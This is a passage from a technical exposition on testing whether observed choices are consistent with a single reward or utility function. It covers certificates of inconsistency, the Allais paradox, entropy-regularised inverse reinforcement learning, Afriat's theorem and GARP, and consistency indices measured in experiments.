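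Such a certificate is short, since it needs at most one more comparison than the reward vector has entries. Anyone can check it without solving the linear program again. The observer can also use it to find which observations conflict and look there for a recording error or a missing feature. If a deterministic expert fails the test with rewards on states and actions, the certificate must combine comparisons from at least two environments, because the 0/−1 reward explains any single environment.

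When an expert randomises in states it reaches, one environment is enough for the certificate. The expert's occupancy measure is then a weighted average of the occupancy measures of several deterministic policies that behave differently. Subtracting each policy's measure from the expert's and averaging the differences with the same weights gives zero.

A certificate also limits the weak explanations that remain. Under any reward that weakly rationalises the behaviour, each term w (r · δ) is at least zero and the terms add up to zero, so each term must be zero. The expert must therefore be exactly indifferent in every comparison that has a positive weight. A related theorem by Erich Stiemke shows that if some certificate gives every comparison a positive weight, all weak explanations treat every comparison as a tie. Otherwise, some weak explanation makes the expert strictly prefer its choice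 in at least one comparison. For the expert who accepted a gamble at 90%, refused it at 80% and accepted it at 70%, weights of 1, 2 and 1 make the three differences cancel, which is why only complete indifference explained those choices.

The conflict between the small prize and the gamble in the first example was different, because the two choices form a certificate only when combined with the observer's assumption that the large prize is better than nothing. This assumption is a third row, with 1 for the large prize and −1 for nothing, and giving it a weight of 0.4 makes the total zero. Either the assumption or the choices could therefore be at fault.

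Komanduru and Honorio describe the same geometry for the one-step inequalities in a single environment with rewards on states. They distinguish three cases, according to whether the origin lies inside the convex hull of the inequalities' coefficient vectors, on its boundary or outside it. A reward that makes the policy strictly optimal exists only in the third case. They write that only the zero reward fits in the first case, but that case cannot occur as they describe it. Every constant reward satisfies all the inequalities, so the vectors lie in a lower-dimensional subspace and their hull has no interior.

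Their analysis of estimation error is more useful, since an observer often has to estimate the transition probabilities from data. Suppose the true problem has margin β for some reward whose absolute values add up to 1. If no entry of the estimated vectors is off by more than β/2, the reward fitted to the estimates still makes the policy optimal in the true environment. In an environment with n states and k actions, the number of samples needed for this accuracy is proportional to n² log(nk)/β². When the margin is exactly zero, even the smallest error can change the answer to the estimated problem, so no finite amount of data is enough.

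### The Allais choices

In 1953 Maurice Allais described two choices between lotteries that became the best-known challenge to expected utility theory. We can treat each choice as an environment where the expert acts once and receives a prize one step later. The reward depends only on the prize.

In environment A, the expert chooses a certain 1 million over a gamble with a 10% chance of 5 million, an 89% chance of 1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In environment B, the expert chooses a 10% chance of 5 million over an 11% chance of 1 million, with nothing otherwise in both cases. Many people find this pair of choices natural. Certainty seems valuable in A, while in B the chances of winning are so similar that the larger prize seems to matter more.

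| Expert's choice minus the alternative | Nothing | 1 million | 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.10 |
| Environment B | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.10 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Equal weights make the rows cancel, so no utility function on the three prizes strictly rationalises both choices. In the lottery interpretation, if a coin toss decides which environment the expert faces, the expert's choices give a 45% chance of nothing, a 50% chance of 1 million and a 5% chance of 5 million. The rejected options give exactly the same chances. A different discount factor in one environment would multiply its row by a positive number, but adjusting the weights could make the rows cancel again.

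Unlike the conflict over the small prize, this one doesn't depend on any assumption about which prizes are better. Risk aversion doesn't help resolve either conflict.

The expert's choices conflict because they violate the *independence axiom* of expected utility theory, which says that if two lotteries share a component, replacing it with something else in both should not change which one a person prefers. Both options in A contain an 89% chance of 1 million, and that 89% chance pays nothing in B. The remaining 11% offers the same choice in both environments, between 1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of 5 million, but the expert chooses the million in A and the gamble in B.

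Weak rationalisation is still possible, but only through exact indifference. If winning nothing has utility 0 and winning 5 million has utility 1, the first choice requires the utility of 1 million to be at least 10/11 and the second requires it to be at most 10/11. At exactly 10/11, both choices are optimal, but so are both rejected options. Although this utility function assigns sensible values to all three prizes, it gives no reason for either choice.

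A small change in the probabilities can break a tie like this. If the chance of 5 million in B were 10.1% instead of 10%, the rows would no longer cancel, and a strict explanation would exist with a margin of 0.001 for utilities between −1 and 1. An observer who had estimated the probabilities from data would need a great deal of it to tell the two situations apart. It can therefore be more informative to ask how large a tolerance the observer needs for a fit than to ask only whether the margin is zero.

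A finer description of the prizes also removes the conflict. Suppose that getting nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than getting nothing otherwise, and the observer counts it as a fourth outcome. The rows then sum to −0.01 for the disappointing nothing and 0.01 for the ordinary one. A strict explanation now exists, and every such explanation gives the disappointing nothing a lower utility than the ordinary one. For example, ordinary nothing could be worth 0, the disappointing kind −0.2, 1 million 0.9 and 5 million 1. This is a plausible account of the choices, but it separates two outcomes according to what else was on offer. If the observer could do this freely, the test would be trivial.

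### Several acceptable policies

Abel and colleagues reach the same linear program from the opposite direction. A designer, Alice, knows how she wants an agent, Bob, to behave and needs a reward function that produces this behaviour. She can specify the task as a set of acceptable deterministic policies. A reward function *realises* this task if all acceptable policies are equally good and strictly better than all others. When the set contains only one policy, this is strict rationalisation in a single environment, except that Abel and colleagues also count policies as different if they differ only in states the agent never reaches.

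Their algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with the *fringe*, the unacceptable policies that differ from some acceptable one in a single state. The program requires all acceptable policies to have equal value and maximises the margin by which that value exceeds the value of every policy in the fringe.

Checking the fringe is enough because of a standard fact about such environments: any policy can be turned into an optimal one through a series of improvements, each in one state. A series that starts from an acceptable policy never leaves the acceptable set, because it would have to pass through the fringe, where every policy is worse than every acceptable one. The optimal policy it ends at is therefore acceptable. A series that starts from an unacceptable policy has to pass through the fringe to reach that optimal policy, so the starting policy is no better than some policy in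 the fringe, and hence worse than every acceptable one.

For several environments that share states and actions, Abel and colleagues combine the constraints of the separate programs. They prove that the resulting algorithm runs in polynomial time and finds a single reward function for the task whenever one exists. They assume the task is the same set of policies in every environment, whereas an observed expert may behave differently in each. The proof still applies in that case, because it only combines lists of inequalities, which need not come from the same task.

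The test's speed depends on letting rewards be any real numbers. Abel and colleagues show that if each reward must be 0 or 1, finding one that satisfies a given list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist. They prove this by translating a standard logic puzzle into comparisons between lotteries, with 0 and 1 standing for false and true. Since each comparison could come from watching an expert choose between two lotteries in a separate environment, testing for a common reward is also NP-hard under this restriction.

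They also prove that a task can be realisable in each of several environments without being realisable in all of them at once. In their example, the agent moves from a starting state to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability, whatever it does. In the first environment, action 1 then keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In the second environment, these effects are swapped. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2.

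In the first environment, an agent that follows this policy ends up in state 1 and stays there, so a reward of 1 for state 1 and −1 for state 2 realises the task. In the second environment, the same policy takes the agent to state 2 and keeps it there, so the opposite rewards realise the task. No single reward on states realises the task in both environments, because it would have to make state 1 both better and worse than state 2.

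The certificate comes from comparing the required policy with its mirror image, which takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in state 2. In the first environment, with γ = 0.95, the required policy spends 18.05 more discounted steps in state 1 than its mirror image does, and 18.05 fewer in state 2. The signs are reversed in the second environment, so the differences from the two environments add up to zero. The only weak explanation values both states equally.

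Abel and colleagues prove this only for rewards that depend on states alone, but suspect that similar cases exist when rewards can also depend on actions. Their example is not such a case, because the 0/−1 reward, with 0 for either action in the starting state, realises the task in both environments.

### More than one kind of reward

No single reward function captures the earlier task of visiting two states in turn and using each of two actions in exactly one of them. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) asks whether several reward functions together can capture such tasks. Each reward function has its own threshold, and a policy is acceptable if its expected total reward under each function meets that function's threshold, even if the policy is not optimal under any of them.

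For the two-state task, two reward functions are enough. The first gives a reward of 1 for each use of the second action and has a threshold of 2, while the other gives −1 for each use and has a threshold of −8. With γ = 0.9, the discounted number of uses is 10 for a policy that always takes the second action, 0 for one that never does, and about 5.3 and 4.7 for the two desired policies, so only the desired policies meet both thresholds.

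Miura gives exact conditions for finite sets of acceptable and unacceptable policies in one environment:

- A single reward function with a threshold separates them exactly when no weighted average of acceptable occupancy measures equals a weighted average of unacceptable ones.
- Several reward functions with thresholds separate them exactly when no single unacceptable occupancy measure is a weighted average of acceptable ones. The number of reward functions never has to exceed the number of unacceptable policies.

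The two-state task violates the first condition, since the average of the two desired policies equals the average of the other two. If only one policy is acceptable, the first condition is the same as Gordan's, because when an expert's occupancy measure is an average of the alternatives' measures, its differences from them can cancel. Across several environments, the certificate for an expert also requires that the average of the expert's policies give each environment the same weight as the average of the alternatives does, because the test compares policies only within an environment.

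The second condition is much easier to satisfy. A deterministic policy's occupancy measure is a corner of the set of attainable measures, so it is never an average of other points in that set. Miura concludes that several reward functions together can realise any set of deterministic policies in one environment, provided no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one. Miura also notes that sets of acceptable policies can violate the independence axiom, as the Allais choices do.

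This flexibility is useful to a designer specifying a task, but for an observer trying to learn from behaviour, it means that a deterministic expert always passes the test in a single environment. The thresholds also don't determine which acceptable policy the expert would choose, so even a successful fit predicts less than one reward function would.

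## What changes when the experts' choices are partly random?

People rarely make the same choice every time they face the same situation. The linear program handles this poorly, because no reward function strictly rationalises a policy that randomises. Entropy-regularised experts randomise because they receive a bonus for it, and for them the test consists of equations instead of inequalities. Some reward function always explains a single policy, but almost no two policies from different environments can be explained by the same reward function unless a common reward produced them.

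### How the bonus works

In each state, the expert receives a bonus of λ times the *entropy* of its action probabilities, −Σ π(a | s) log π(a | s). Entropy is zero if the expert always takes the same action and highest if all actions are equally likely. The positive number λ sets the weight of entropy relative to reward.

Let V(s) be the highest expected total of rewards and bonuses from state s, and let Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) be the value of taking action a first. The optimal policy, as Cao and colleagues set it out, is

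π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / λ).

Every action has some probability, and better actions are more likely. As λ shrinks towards zero, the expert comes closer to always taking the best action.

When choices are partly random, each reward function has exactly one optimal policy, so weak and strict rationalisation coincide. The all-zero reward no longer explains every behaviour, because under it the expert cares only about the bonus and takes all actions equally often. The probabilities show how much better one action is than another, since λ log(π(a | s) / π(b | s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b). If the expert takes a three times as often as b, then a is better by λ log 3, or about 1.1λ. Without the randomness, an expert who always takes a shows only that a is at least as good as b.

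### Every fully random policy has an explanation

Taking logarithms in the formula for the optimal policy and solving for the reward gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

with v = V. Cao and colleagues prove that this also works in reverse. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. The formula then gives the only reward function that makes the policy optimal with v as its value function.

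When v = 0, the reward is λ log π(a | s). For an expert who follows π, the expected reward and the bonus cancel, so the total is zero. An expert who uses different probabilities q in some state gets −λ Σ q(a) log(q(a) / π(a | s)) there, which is always negative. So π is the only optimal policy. The remaining terms are the earlier trivial reward with v in place of φ, and they add the same amount, v(s₀), to every policy's total.

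Like the 0/−1 reward for deterministic experts, the reward λ log π just restates the expert's policy. With S states and A actions, a reward function has SA entries, but the policy supplies only S(A − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves one free number per state, v(s). In a simulation with 10 states and 5 actions, Cao and colleagues fitted a reward to one policy from six random starting points. All six rewards reproduced the policy almost exactly, but they differed from one another and from the true reward. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) derive the same family of rewards for continuous states. They use least squares to pick one member, which they present as a representative of the family, not as the true reward.

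When rewards can depend only on states, even a single policy may have no reward that explains it. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for such a reward to exist and work it out for a controller who pushes some quantity, such as a temperature, up or down in each period. If the noise is constant and the reward is a quadratic function of the temperature alone, the average push must cancel the entire effect of the current temperature on the next one. No such reward explains a controller who corrects only half of each deviation, but a reward that also penalises large pushes could.

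### Two environments give one linear system

Now suppose that experts in two environments share a reward function and the same λ. The formula must give the same r(s, a) in both, so for every state and action

v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′) − v₂(s) + γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′) = λ log π₂(a | s) − λ log π₁(a | s).

Rolland and colleagues write the system as Mv = b, where v is the vector of the 2S unknown values v₁(s) and v₂(s). The matrix M depends only on the environments, and the vector b lists the differences in log-probabilities. They use the rank of M to work out when two policies determine the reward up to a constant. They assume a common reward, which guarantees that the system has a solution. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also assumes one reward for a family of environments.

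The same system can test whether the experts share a reward. If they do, their two value functions solve the system. If some v₁ and v₂ solve it, the formula gives the same reward for both experts, and that reward makes both policies optimal. A common reward therefore exists exactly when b lies in the *range* of M, the set of all vectors that M can produce. Cao and colleagues note in a proof that no consistent reward exists if the system has no solution. Rolland and colleagues' algorithm checks the rank of M and then computes a least-squares solution, but it does not check whether that solution satisfies the equations, so it would return a reward even for experts who share none. Checking the leftover error would turn the algorithm into an existence test.

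Suppose an expert is in either a warm room or a cold room and can stay or switch to the other. Let γ be 0.5 in one environment and 0.9 in the other. The advantage of staying in the warm room is a difference in immediate rewards plus γ(V(warm) − V(cold)). In the cold room, it is another difference in immediate rewards plus γ(V(cold) − V(warm)). The γ terms cancel when we add the two advantages, so the sum does not depend on γ. Each advantage is λ times the logarithm of the odds of staying, so the product of the two odds must be the same in both environments.

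| Policy | Odds of staying in the warm room | Odds of staying in the cold room | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 |
| γ = 0.9, common reward exists | 8 to 1 | 1 to 4 | 2 |
| γ = 0.9, no common reward | 8 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 2⅔ |

If the experts cannot share a reward, this can again be proved with a certificate, a set of positive or negative weights for which the weighted rows of M sum to zero but the weighted entries of b do not. Here the weights are 1 for staying in each room and −1 for switching from each. In general, the weights describe a change in discounted visits that is possible in both environments. Each policy's log-probabilities imply a value for that change, and the experts can share a reward only if the two values are equal.

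### Counting the conditions

The system has AS equations. The matrix has 2S columns, but its rank is at most 2S − 1, because adding a constant to the reward changes v₁ and v₂ without affecting either policy. The vector b must therefore satisfy at least

AS − (2S − 1) = (A − 2)S + 1

independent conditions. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35 every time. That leaves 90 − 35 = 55 conditions. Counting parameters gives the same answer. Two policies contain 2 × 18 × 4 = 144 independent numbers, while a reward function has 90 entries and a constant shift has no effect, so rewards can vary the pair of policies in only 89 independent ways.

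With one state, the left side of the equation is the same for every action, so the ratio π₂(a) / π₁(a) must be too. Since both sets of probabilities add up to one, the ratio is 1. The two policies must therefore be identical, which amounts to A − 1 conditions, as the formula predicts. Nothing the expert does in a one-state environment affects the future, so a change in the discount factor gives the expert no reason to act differently.

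For N experts, Rolland and colleagues add a block of equations that compares the first expert with each of the others. The system has (N − 1)AS equations and rank at most NS − 1, so at least (N − 1)AS − NS + 1 conditions must hold. With 18 states and 5 actions, a third expert raises the minimum from 55 to 127. The 72 extra conditions match the 18 × 4 independent numbers in the third policy, because once two policies have fixed the reward up to a constant, the reward determines the third policy completely.

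A lower rank leaves the reward less certain but makes the test stricter. If the two environments are identical, the rank is only S and the policies must be identical, so 72 conditions must hold instead of 55. Rolland and colleagues also study a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity changes for reasons beyond its control. With 400 states and 20 actions, the rank is 552 instead of the maximum of 799, so 7,448 conditions must hold instead of 7,201. If the reward must also be a weighted sum of three features (sales, existing capital and new investment), 15,197 conditions must hold.

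### Why almost every pair of policies fails

Two policies picked at random have zero probability of satisfying even one of these equations exactly. The test for fully optimal experts is easier to pass because it uses inequalities. A small change in the reward usually leaves a deterministic optimal policy unchanged, so a range of rewards can explain the same choices. For an entropy-regularised expert, almost any change in the reward changes the action probabilities. Passing the test exactly is therefore strong evidence for a common reward, but a failure may have many causes.

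One cause is sampling, because an observer usually estimates a policy from how often the expert takes each action, and these frequencies differ slightly from the true probabilities. Suppose two experts in a one-state environment both choose the first of two actions 70% of the time. If the observer sees 100 choices from each, the two frequencies match exactly only about 6% of the time, and with 10,000 choices, about 0.6% of the time. More data brings the frequencies closer together but makes an exact match less likely. If the expert never takes some action in the sample, its estimated log-probability is minus infinity and the equations are undefined.

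The observer therefore has to test whether the equations fail by more than chance would explain. In a standard likelihood-ratio test, the degrees of freedom equal the number of conditions. With 55 conditions and plenty of data, the test statistic would average about 55 if the experts shared a reward, and a much larger value would count against a common reward.

In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use similar equations to detect when an expert's reward changes over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, extending an interval until no single reward explains the behaviour within it, then starts a new interval. They tested it in a 5-by-5 grid with 50 time steps, using 10 random sequences of rewards with five changes each. Given the exact policies, the algorithm found every change in all 10 sequences.

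When policies are estimated, the test allows each equation an error margin that depends on the number of observations. Rare actions need the widest margins, because a small error in a small probability produces a large error in its logarithm. The algorithm found all five changes with 8 million simulated runs, but only 1.1 on average with 200,000, because margins wide enough to absorb the noise also hid most of the real changes. Such a test can therefore accept a common reward that does not exist.

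In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) look for the reward whose optimal policy comes closest to the expert's behaviour. Their guarantees hold even if no reward in the class reproduces that behaviour exactly.

### Assumptions about randomness and patience

The value of λ does not matter if it is the same in both environments and the observer has not fixed the units of reward. Doubling λ doubles b, and 2b is in the range of M exactly when b is. But a difference in λ between the environments can change whether a common reward explains both policies. Suppose each environment has one state and the same two actions, and the expert chooses the first action 70% of the time in one environment and 60% in the other. No common reward explains both policies with the same λ, but one does if λ is about 2.1 times as large in the second environment, perhaps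 because the expert was tired or distracted there. Letting the observer choose the ratio of the two λs removes at most one condition, so at least 54 of the 55 would remain.

The form of the bonus matters too. Rolland and colleagues show that their identification result also holds for a large family of other bonuses. The matrix stays the same, but other functions of the probabilities replace the logarithms in b. In the example with two rooms, suppose the bonus is replaced by a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared probabilities, which also encourages randomness. The condition then depends on the probability of staying minus the probability of switching, summed over both rooms. This sum is about 0.27 for the policy at γ = 0.5 and 0.18 for the policy that passed at γ = 0.9. The same behaviour therefore has a common reward under one bonus but not under the other.

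The discount factor γ can also change the result of the test. If two environments differ only in γ and the observer wrongly assumes it is the same in both, the environments look identical and only identical policies pass. The same happens if the observer assumes that γ is zero in both, whatever the transition probabilities. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular maximum-entropy methods implicitly treat the expert as caring only about immediate reward.

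### The same model in econometrics

Economists have studied these equations since the 1980s as *dynamic discrete choice* models. John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines is a well-known example. In these models, the person maximises expected reward without any bonus for randomness, but in each period every action also brings a gain or loss that the observer can't see. The person knows these gains and losses and accounts for them when choosing the best action, so the choices look random only to the observer.

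Kang proves that the two models are equivalent if the shocks are independent and follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, which has a lopsided bell shape. The probability that an action is the best option then equals the probability in the formula for the entropy-regularised expert, and the expected value of the best option is V(s), up to a constant. The two models therefore can't be distinguished from observed choices. A failed test might mean that the shocks follow a different distribution, even if the person's reward never changed.

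Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that, whatever choice probabilities we observe in a single environment and whatever discount factor we assume, some reward function fits them. Abbring and Daljord (2018) conclude in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that choice data cannot falsify these models without further restrictions. Researchers usually pick a plausible discount factor, such as 0.95. One number in each state is still free, so they often set the reward of one action, such as replacing the engine in Rust's study, to zero in every state.

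Setting one action's reward to zero in every state is harmless when the aim is to explain one policy, but Abbring and Daljord warn that it can affect predictions about changed circumstances. It also makes the test across environments stricter. Two different environments typically determine the rewards up to a single added constant, so setting 18 rewards to zero adds 17 conditions. For 18 states and 5 actions, the total number of conditions rises from 55 to 72, and experts who share a reward can fail the test if the assumed zeros are wrong.

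Abbring and Daljord study a different kind of restriction, where something affects a person's future prospects but not the current reward. For example, news about next year's game consoles may affect whether someone buys a console today, but not how much they would enjoy it. Such *exclusion restrictions* narrow the possible discount factors, usually to a finite set, and they can conflict with the data. Joint rationalisability has the same structure. If the discount factor is the same in both environments, we can treat the environment's label as part of the state. Assuming a common reward then means assuming that the label affects what happens next but not the current reward.

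*Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) shows that restrictions on the shape of the reward function can also help to identify the discount factor. Abbring and Daljord cite evidence that estimates of the discount factor vary substantially between populations and kinds of choice, so estimating it is often safer than assuming a value. The same evidence often contradicts the assumption that the discount factor is constant, since many people give extra weight to the present. Someone who does this could want the same things in every environment and still fail the test.

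## How do economists test choices for consistency with one utility function?

Economists test for a common utility function using only the basket of goods a shopper bought at each set of prices, rather than a full policy. They allow almost any utility function that increases with the amount of each good. Each budget is an environment, because prices and income determine which baskets the shopper can afford. A utility function explains the purchases if, in every budget, the shopper bought an affordable basket with the highest utility.

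### A conflict between two purchases

Suppose a shopper spends £20 a week on packets of coffee and tea, and prices change between two weeks.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Basket bought | Cost of the other week's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £1 | £2 | 4 coffee, 8 tea | £13 |
| Week 2 | £2 | £1 | 9 coffee, 2 tea | £16 |

In week 1, the shopper could have bought the week 2 basket and spent the remaining £7 on more of both goods. If utility rises with every good, the week 1 basket must therefore have higher utility than the week 2 basket. But in week 2, the shopper could have bought the week 1 basket with £4 to spare, so by the same reasoning the week 2 basket must have the higher utility. These rankings contradict each other, so no utility function that rises with every good can explain both purchases.

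A shopper who buys a basket reveals a preference for it over every basket that cost no more, and a strict preference over every basket that cost less. The *Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP) rules out cycles that contain a strict preference, so if a chain of revealed preferences leads from basket x to basket y, the shopper must not reveal a strict preference for y over x. With only two goods, comparing baskets in pairs is enough (*Ever since Ellsberg*, 2026). With more goods, three or more baskets can form a cycle even when no two of them conflict.

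The shopper can fail this test only because utility has to rise with every good. Nishimura, Ok and Quah (2016) point out in *A Comprehensive Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* that without this requirement, total indifference would explain any choices. The requirement means that the shopper must strictly prefer the chosen basket to any cheaper one, but may still be indifferent between it and others that cost the same.

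### Afriat's theorem

Suppose the observer has N purchases, with prices p_k and basket x_k in budget k, and all prices are positive. By Afriat's theorem, which Krishnamurthy states and proves in a simplified case, the following are equivalent:

- Some utility function that strictly rises with every good makes each basket optimal in its budget.
- The purchases satisfy GARP.
- There are numbers φ_k and positive numbers λ_k such that, for every pair of purchases k and s,

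φ_s − φ_k ≤ λ_k p_k · (x_s − x_k).

Here φ_k is the utility of basket k, and λ_k is the extra utility that one more pound would bring in budget k. If utility is smooth and concave (each extra packet adds no more than the one before), it never rises above its tangent, so the utility of x_s is at most φ_k plus the slope at x_k times the change in the basket. At an optimal basket containing both goods, the slope is λ_k times the prices, or λ_k p_k, which gives the inequality.

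For the shopper with the conflicting purchases, the inequalities are φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ −7λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −4λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −7λ₁ − 4λ₂, which is impossible when both λs are positive.

Now suppose the shopper had instead bought 4 packets of coffee and 12 of tea in week 2. This basket would have cost £28 in week 1, so only the second purchase reveals a preference between the two baskets. The inequalities become φ₂ − φ₁ ≤ 8λ₁ and φ₁ − φ₂ ≤ −4λ₂, and one solution is φ₁ = 0, φ₂ = 5 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1. Any solution leads directly to a utility function, the smallest of the N expressions φ_k + λ_k p_k · (x − x_k). For c packets of coffee and t packets of tea, this is

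U(c, t) = min(c + 2t − 20, 2c + t − 15).

In week 1, c + 2t cannot exceed 20, so U is at most 0, the utility of the basket bought. In week 2, 2c + t cannot exceed 20, so U is at most 5, again the utility of the basket bought.

The harder part of the theorem is proving that GARP guarantees a solution to the inequalities. The proof is short if no other observed basket ever costs exactly as much as the one bought. In that case, the shopper must have bought at least one basket when none of the others was affordable. Otherwise, one could start from any basket, move to another that was affordable when the shopper bought the first, and continue in this way until a basket repeated, which would violate GARP. One can set that basket aside, solve the inequalities for the others, and then choose its φ low enough to satisfy the others' inequalities and its λ high enough to satisfy its own. A high enough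 λ exists because every other basket cost more than the shopper spent when buying this one.

The constructed utility function is always concave, so no finite set of purchases from ordinary budgets can show that a shopper's utility is increasing but not concave. Purchases also cannot determine the scale of utility, since any increasing transformation of U ranks the baskets the same way. The observer can check GARP in a number of steps proportional to N³, or solve a linear program with N² inequalities and 2N unknowns. The program can require every λ to be at least 1, because multiplying a solution by a positive number gives another solution.

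### What expected utility adds

The consistent shopper would fail a test that required utility to be linear in the goods. Suppose each packet of coffee is worth a and each packet of tea is worth b, whatever else is in the basket. In week 1, tea cost twice as much as coffee, so buying both was optimal only if b = 2a. In week 2, coffee cost twice as much as tea, so buying both was optimal only if a = 2b. Both equations hold only if a and b are zero, which would make the goods worthless to the shopper.

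Expected utility has this linear form, but in probabilities instead of goods. A 20% chance of a prize contributes exactly twice as much as a 10% chance, whatever the other prizes are. Economists studying consumers have no reason to assume that utility is linear in goods, since the tenth packet of tea may be worth less than the first. In sequential problems, the attainable occupancy measures serve as the budget, and expected reward is linear in them.

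The Allais choices are inconsistent only if utility must be linear in the probabilities. Nishimura and colleagues extend Afriat's theorem to lotteries and require only that utility rise when a lottery improves the chances of better prizes. The Allais choices meet this requirement. They fit, for example, a ranking that puts the certain million first, then the gamble the expert rejected for it, then the 10% chance of 5 million, and last the 11% chance of 1 million. The certificate of failure for policies can add up comparisons between unrelated lotteries, whereas purchases violate GARP only if the comparisons form a cycle.

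The two tests also need different observations. A single purchase shows the whole basket, but an observer usually has to watch an expert many times to learn a policy, because each run shows only some of the states. Each new budget also adds two unknowns, φ and λ, to Afriat's inequalities, whereas a new environment adds restrictions on the same reward function.

### How badly do the choices fail?

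One careless purchase can make the data violate GARP, so economists also measure how far the data are from satisfying it. *Afriat's efficiency index* does this by weakening every comparison by the same proportion. At efficiency level e, a purchase reveals a preference only over baskets that cost at most e times what the shopper spent. The index is the highest value of e below which there are no violations. In the coffee and tea example, the week 1 basket would have cost £16 in week 2, or 80% of what the shopper spent that week. For any e below 0.8, the week 2 purchase no longer reveals a preference over the week 1 basket and the cycle disappears, so the index is 0.8.

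*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) compares an index of 0.95 to throwing away 5% of the budget. More exactly, it means that under some increasing utility function, each chosen basket is at least as good as any basket more than 5% cheaper.

*Varian's index* allows a different efficiency level for each purchase and is the highest average level at which all violations disappear. The observer can leave week 1 at 1 and reduce week 2 to just under 0.8, which gives an index of 0.9. Reducing week 1 instead would require a level below 0.65, which gives a lower average.

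The *Houtman–Maks index* is the largest fraction of purchases that satisfy GARP together. Here it is one half, since either purchase is consistent alone. For environments in general, this is the largest share in which the behaviour is jointly rationalisable. (Some authors report the fraction to remove instead, including *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026).)

The measures diverge when the shopper makes more purchases. Suppose the shopper makes 25, including the same two, and the other 23 cause no conflicts.

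| Index | The two purchases alone | All 25 purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Varian | 0.90 | 0.992 |
| Houtman–Maks | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Afriat's index depends on the most serious conflict, so further consistent purchases cannot raise it. It is the easiest to compute, because the observer can check GARP at successive levels of e, halving the remaining interval each time. Krishnamurthy notes that computing either of the other two indices is NP-hard, so economists formulate them as *mixed-integer programs*, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. These programs can take a long time to solve when there are many purchases.

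The Houtman–Maks index applies to more kinds of choice than Afriat's index, which shrinks every budget towards a fixed point. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) prefers the Houtman–Maks index because shrinking budgets makes sense only if more is always better. Shrinking would not work for policies either, since every occupancy measure in an environment has the same total, 1/(1 − γ). The optimality gap is a more natural measure for policies.

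### How consistent are people?

In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran one of the largest experiments of this kind, with 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. Each person faced 25 budgets online and divided points between two accounts in each, knowing that only one account would pay out and that both were equally likely. The computer varied how many points in one account a person had to give up for a point in the other. At the end, it picked one budget at random, and the person received €0.25 for each point in the account that paid out.

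Afriat's index averaged 0.881, so budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a person's violations. Choi and colleagues found that scores were 3.3 percentage points lower among people with low incomes and 5.1 points lower among older people. People whose scores were one standard deviation higher lived in households with 15–19% more wealth, after adjusting for income, education and other characteristics. This is a correlation, but it persisted when the researchers also controlled for past income.

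A person can have a high index without choosing sensibly. Someone who always put every point in the first account would have an index of 1, although in many rounds the second account offered more points with the same chance of paying out. To detect such behaviour, Choi and colleagues combined each person's choices with their mirror image, in which the two accounts and their prices swap places. A person who cares only about the possible payments and their chances should be as consistent in the combined data as in the original, but the average index fell to 0.733. Even a person with no violations in the combined data may not maximise expected utility, because GARP does not require utility to be linear in probabilities.

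The scores also depend on how easily the budgets could have revealed a conflict. If one budget lies entirely inside another, a shopper who spends all the money in both can't violate GARP, whatever they buy. Two purchases can conflict only if their budget lines cross. Researchers therefore compare people's scores with those of simulated shoppers who choose at random.

In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for 1,055 supermarket customers in southern China. In an experiment like the Dutch one, the customers faced 22 budgets with 11 options each. Their average index was 0.941, and 28.2% had no violations. Only 1.5% of simulated shoppers scored above 0.9, so the budgets gave random choosers many chances to violate consistency.

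Chen and colleagues also had records of the same people's purchases of meat and vegetables over 24 months. The average index for these purchases was almost the same, 0.946, but people's scores in the two settings were uncorrelated, as were their Houtman–Maks scores and two other measures. In a separate experiment with 302 customers, scores for choices about risk correlated at 0.41 with scores for sharing money with a stranger and at 0.31 with scores for choosing food.

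The average scores were similar, but the scores from the experiment were much more informative. For each person, Chen and colleagues shuffled the spending shares among that person's budgets and checked whether the real choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. At the 5% significance level, 77% of people passed this check in the experiment but only 23% did in the supermarket. Many shoppers who looked nearly consistent could therefore have reached similar scores without responding systematically to prices. Chen and colleagues also found that the season, discounts and the time of day affected consistency in the supermarket. A single utility function for meat and vegetables leaves out such influences, so a violation might reflect a change in what the shopper wanted.

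### Choices recorded with error

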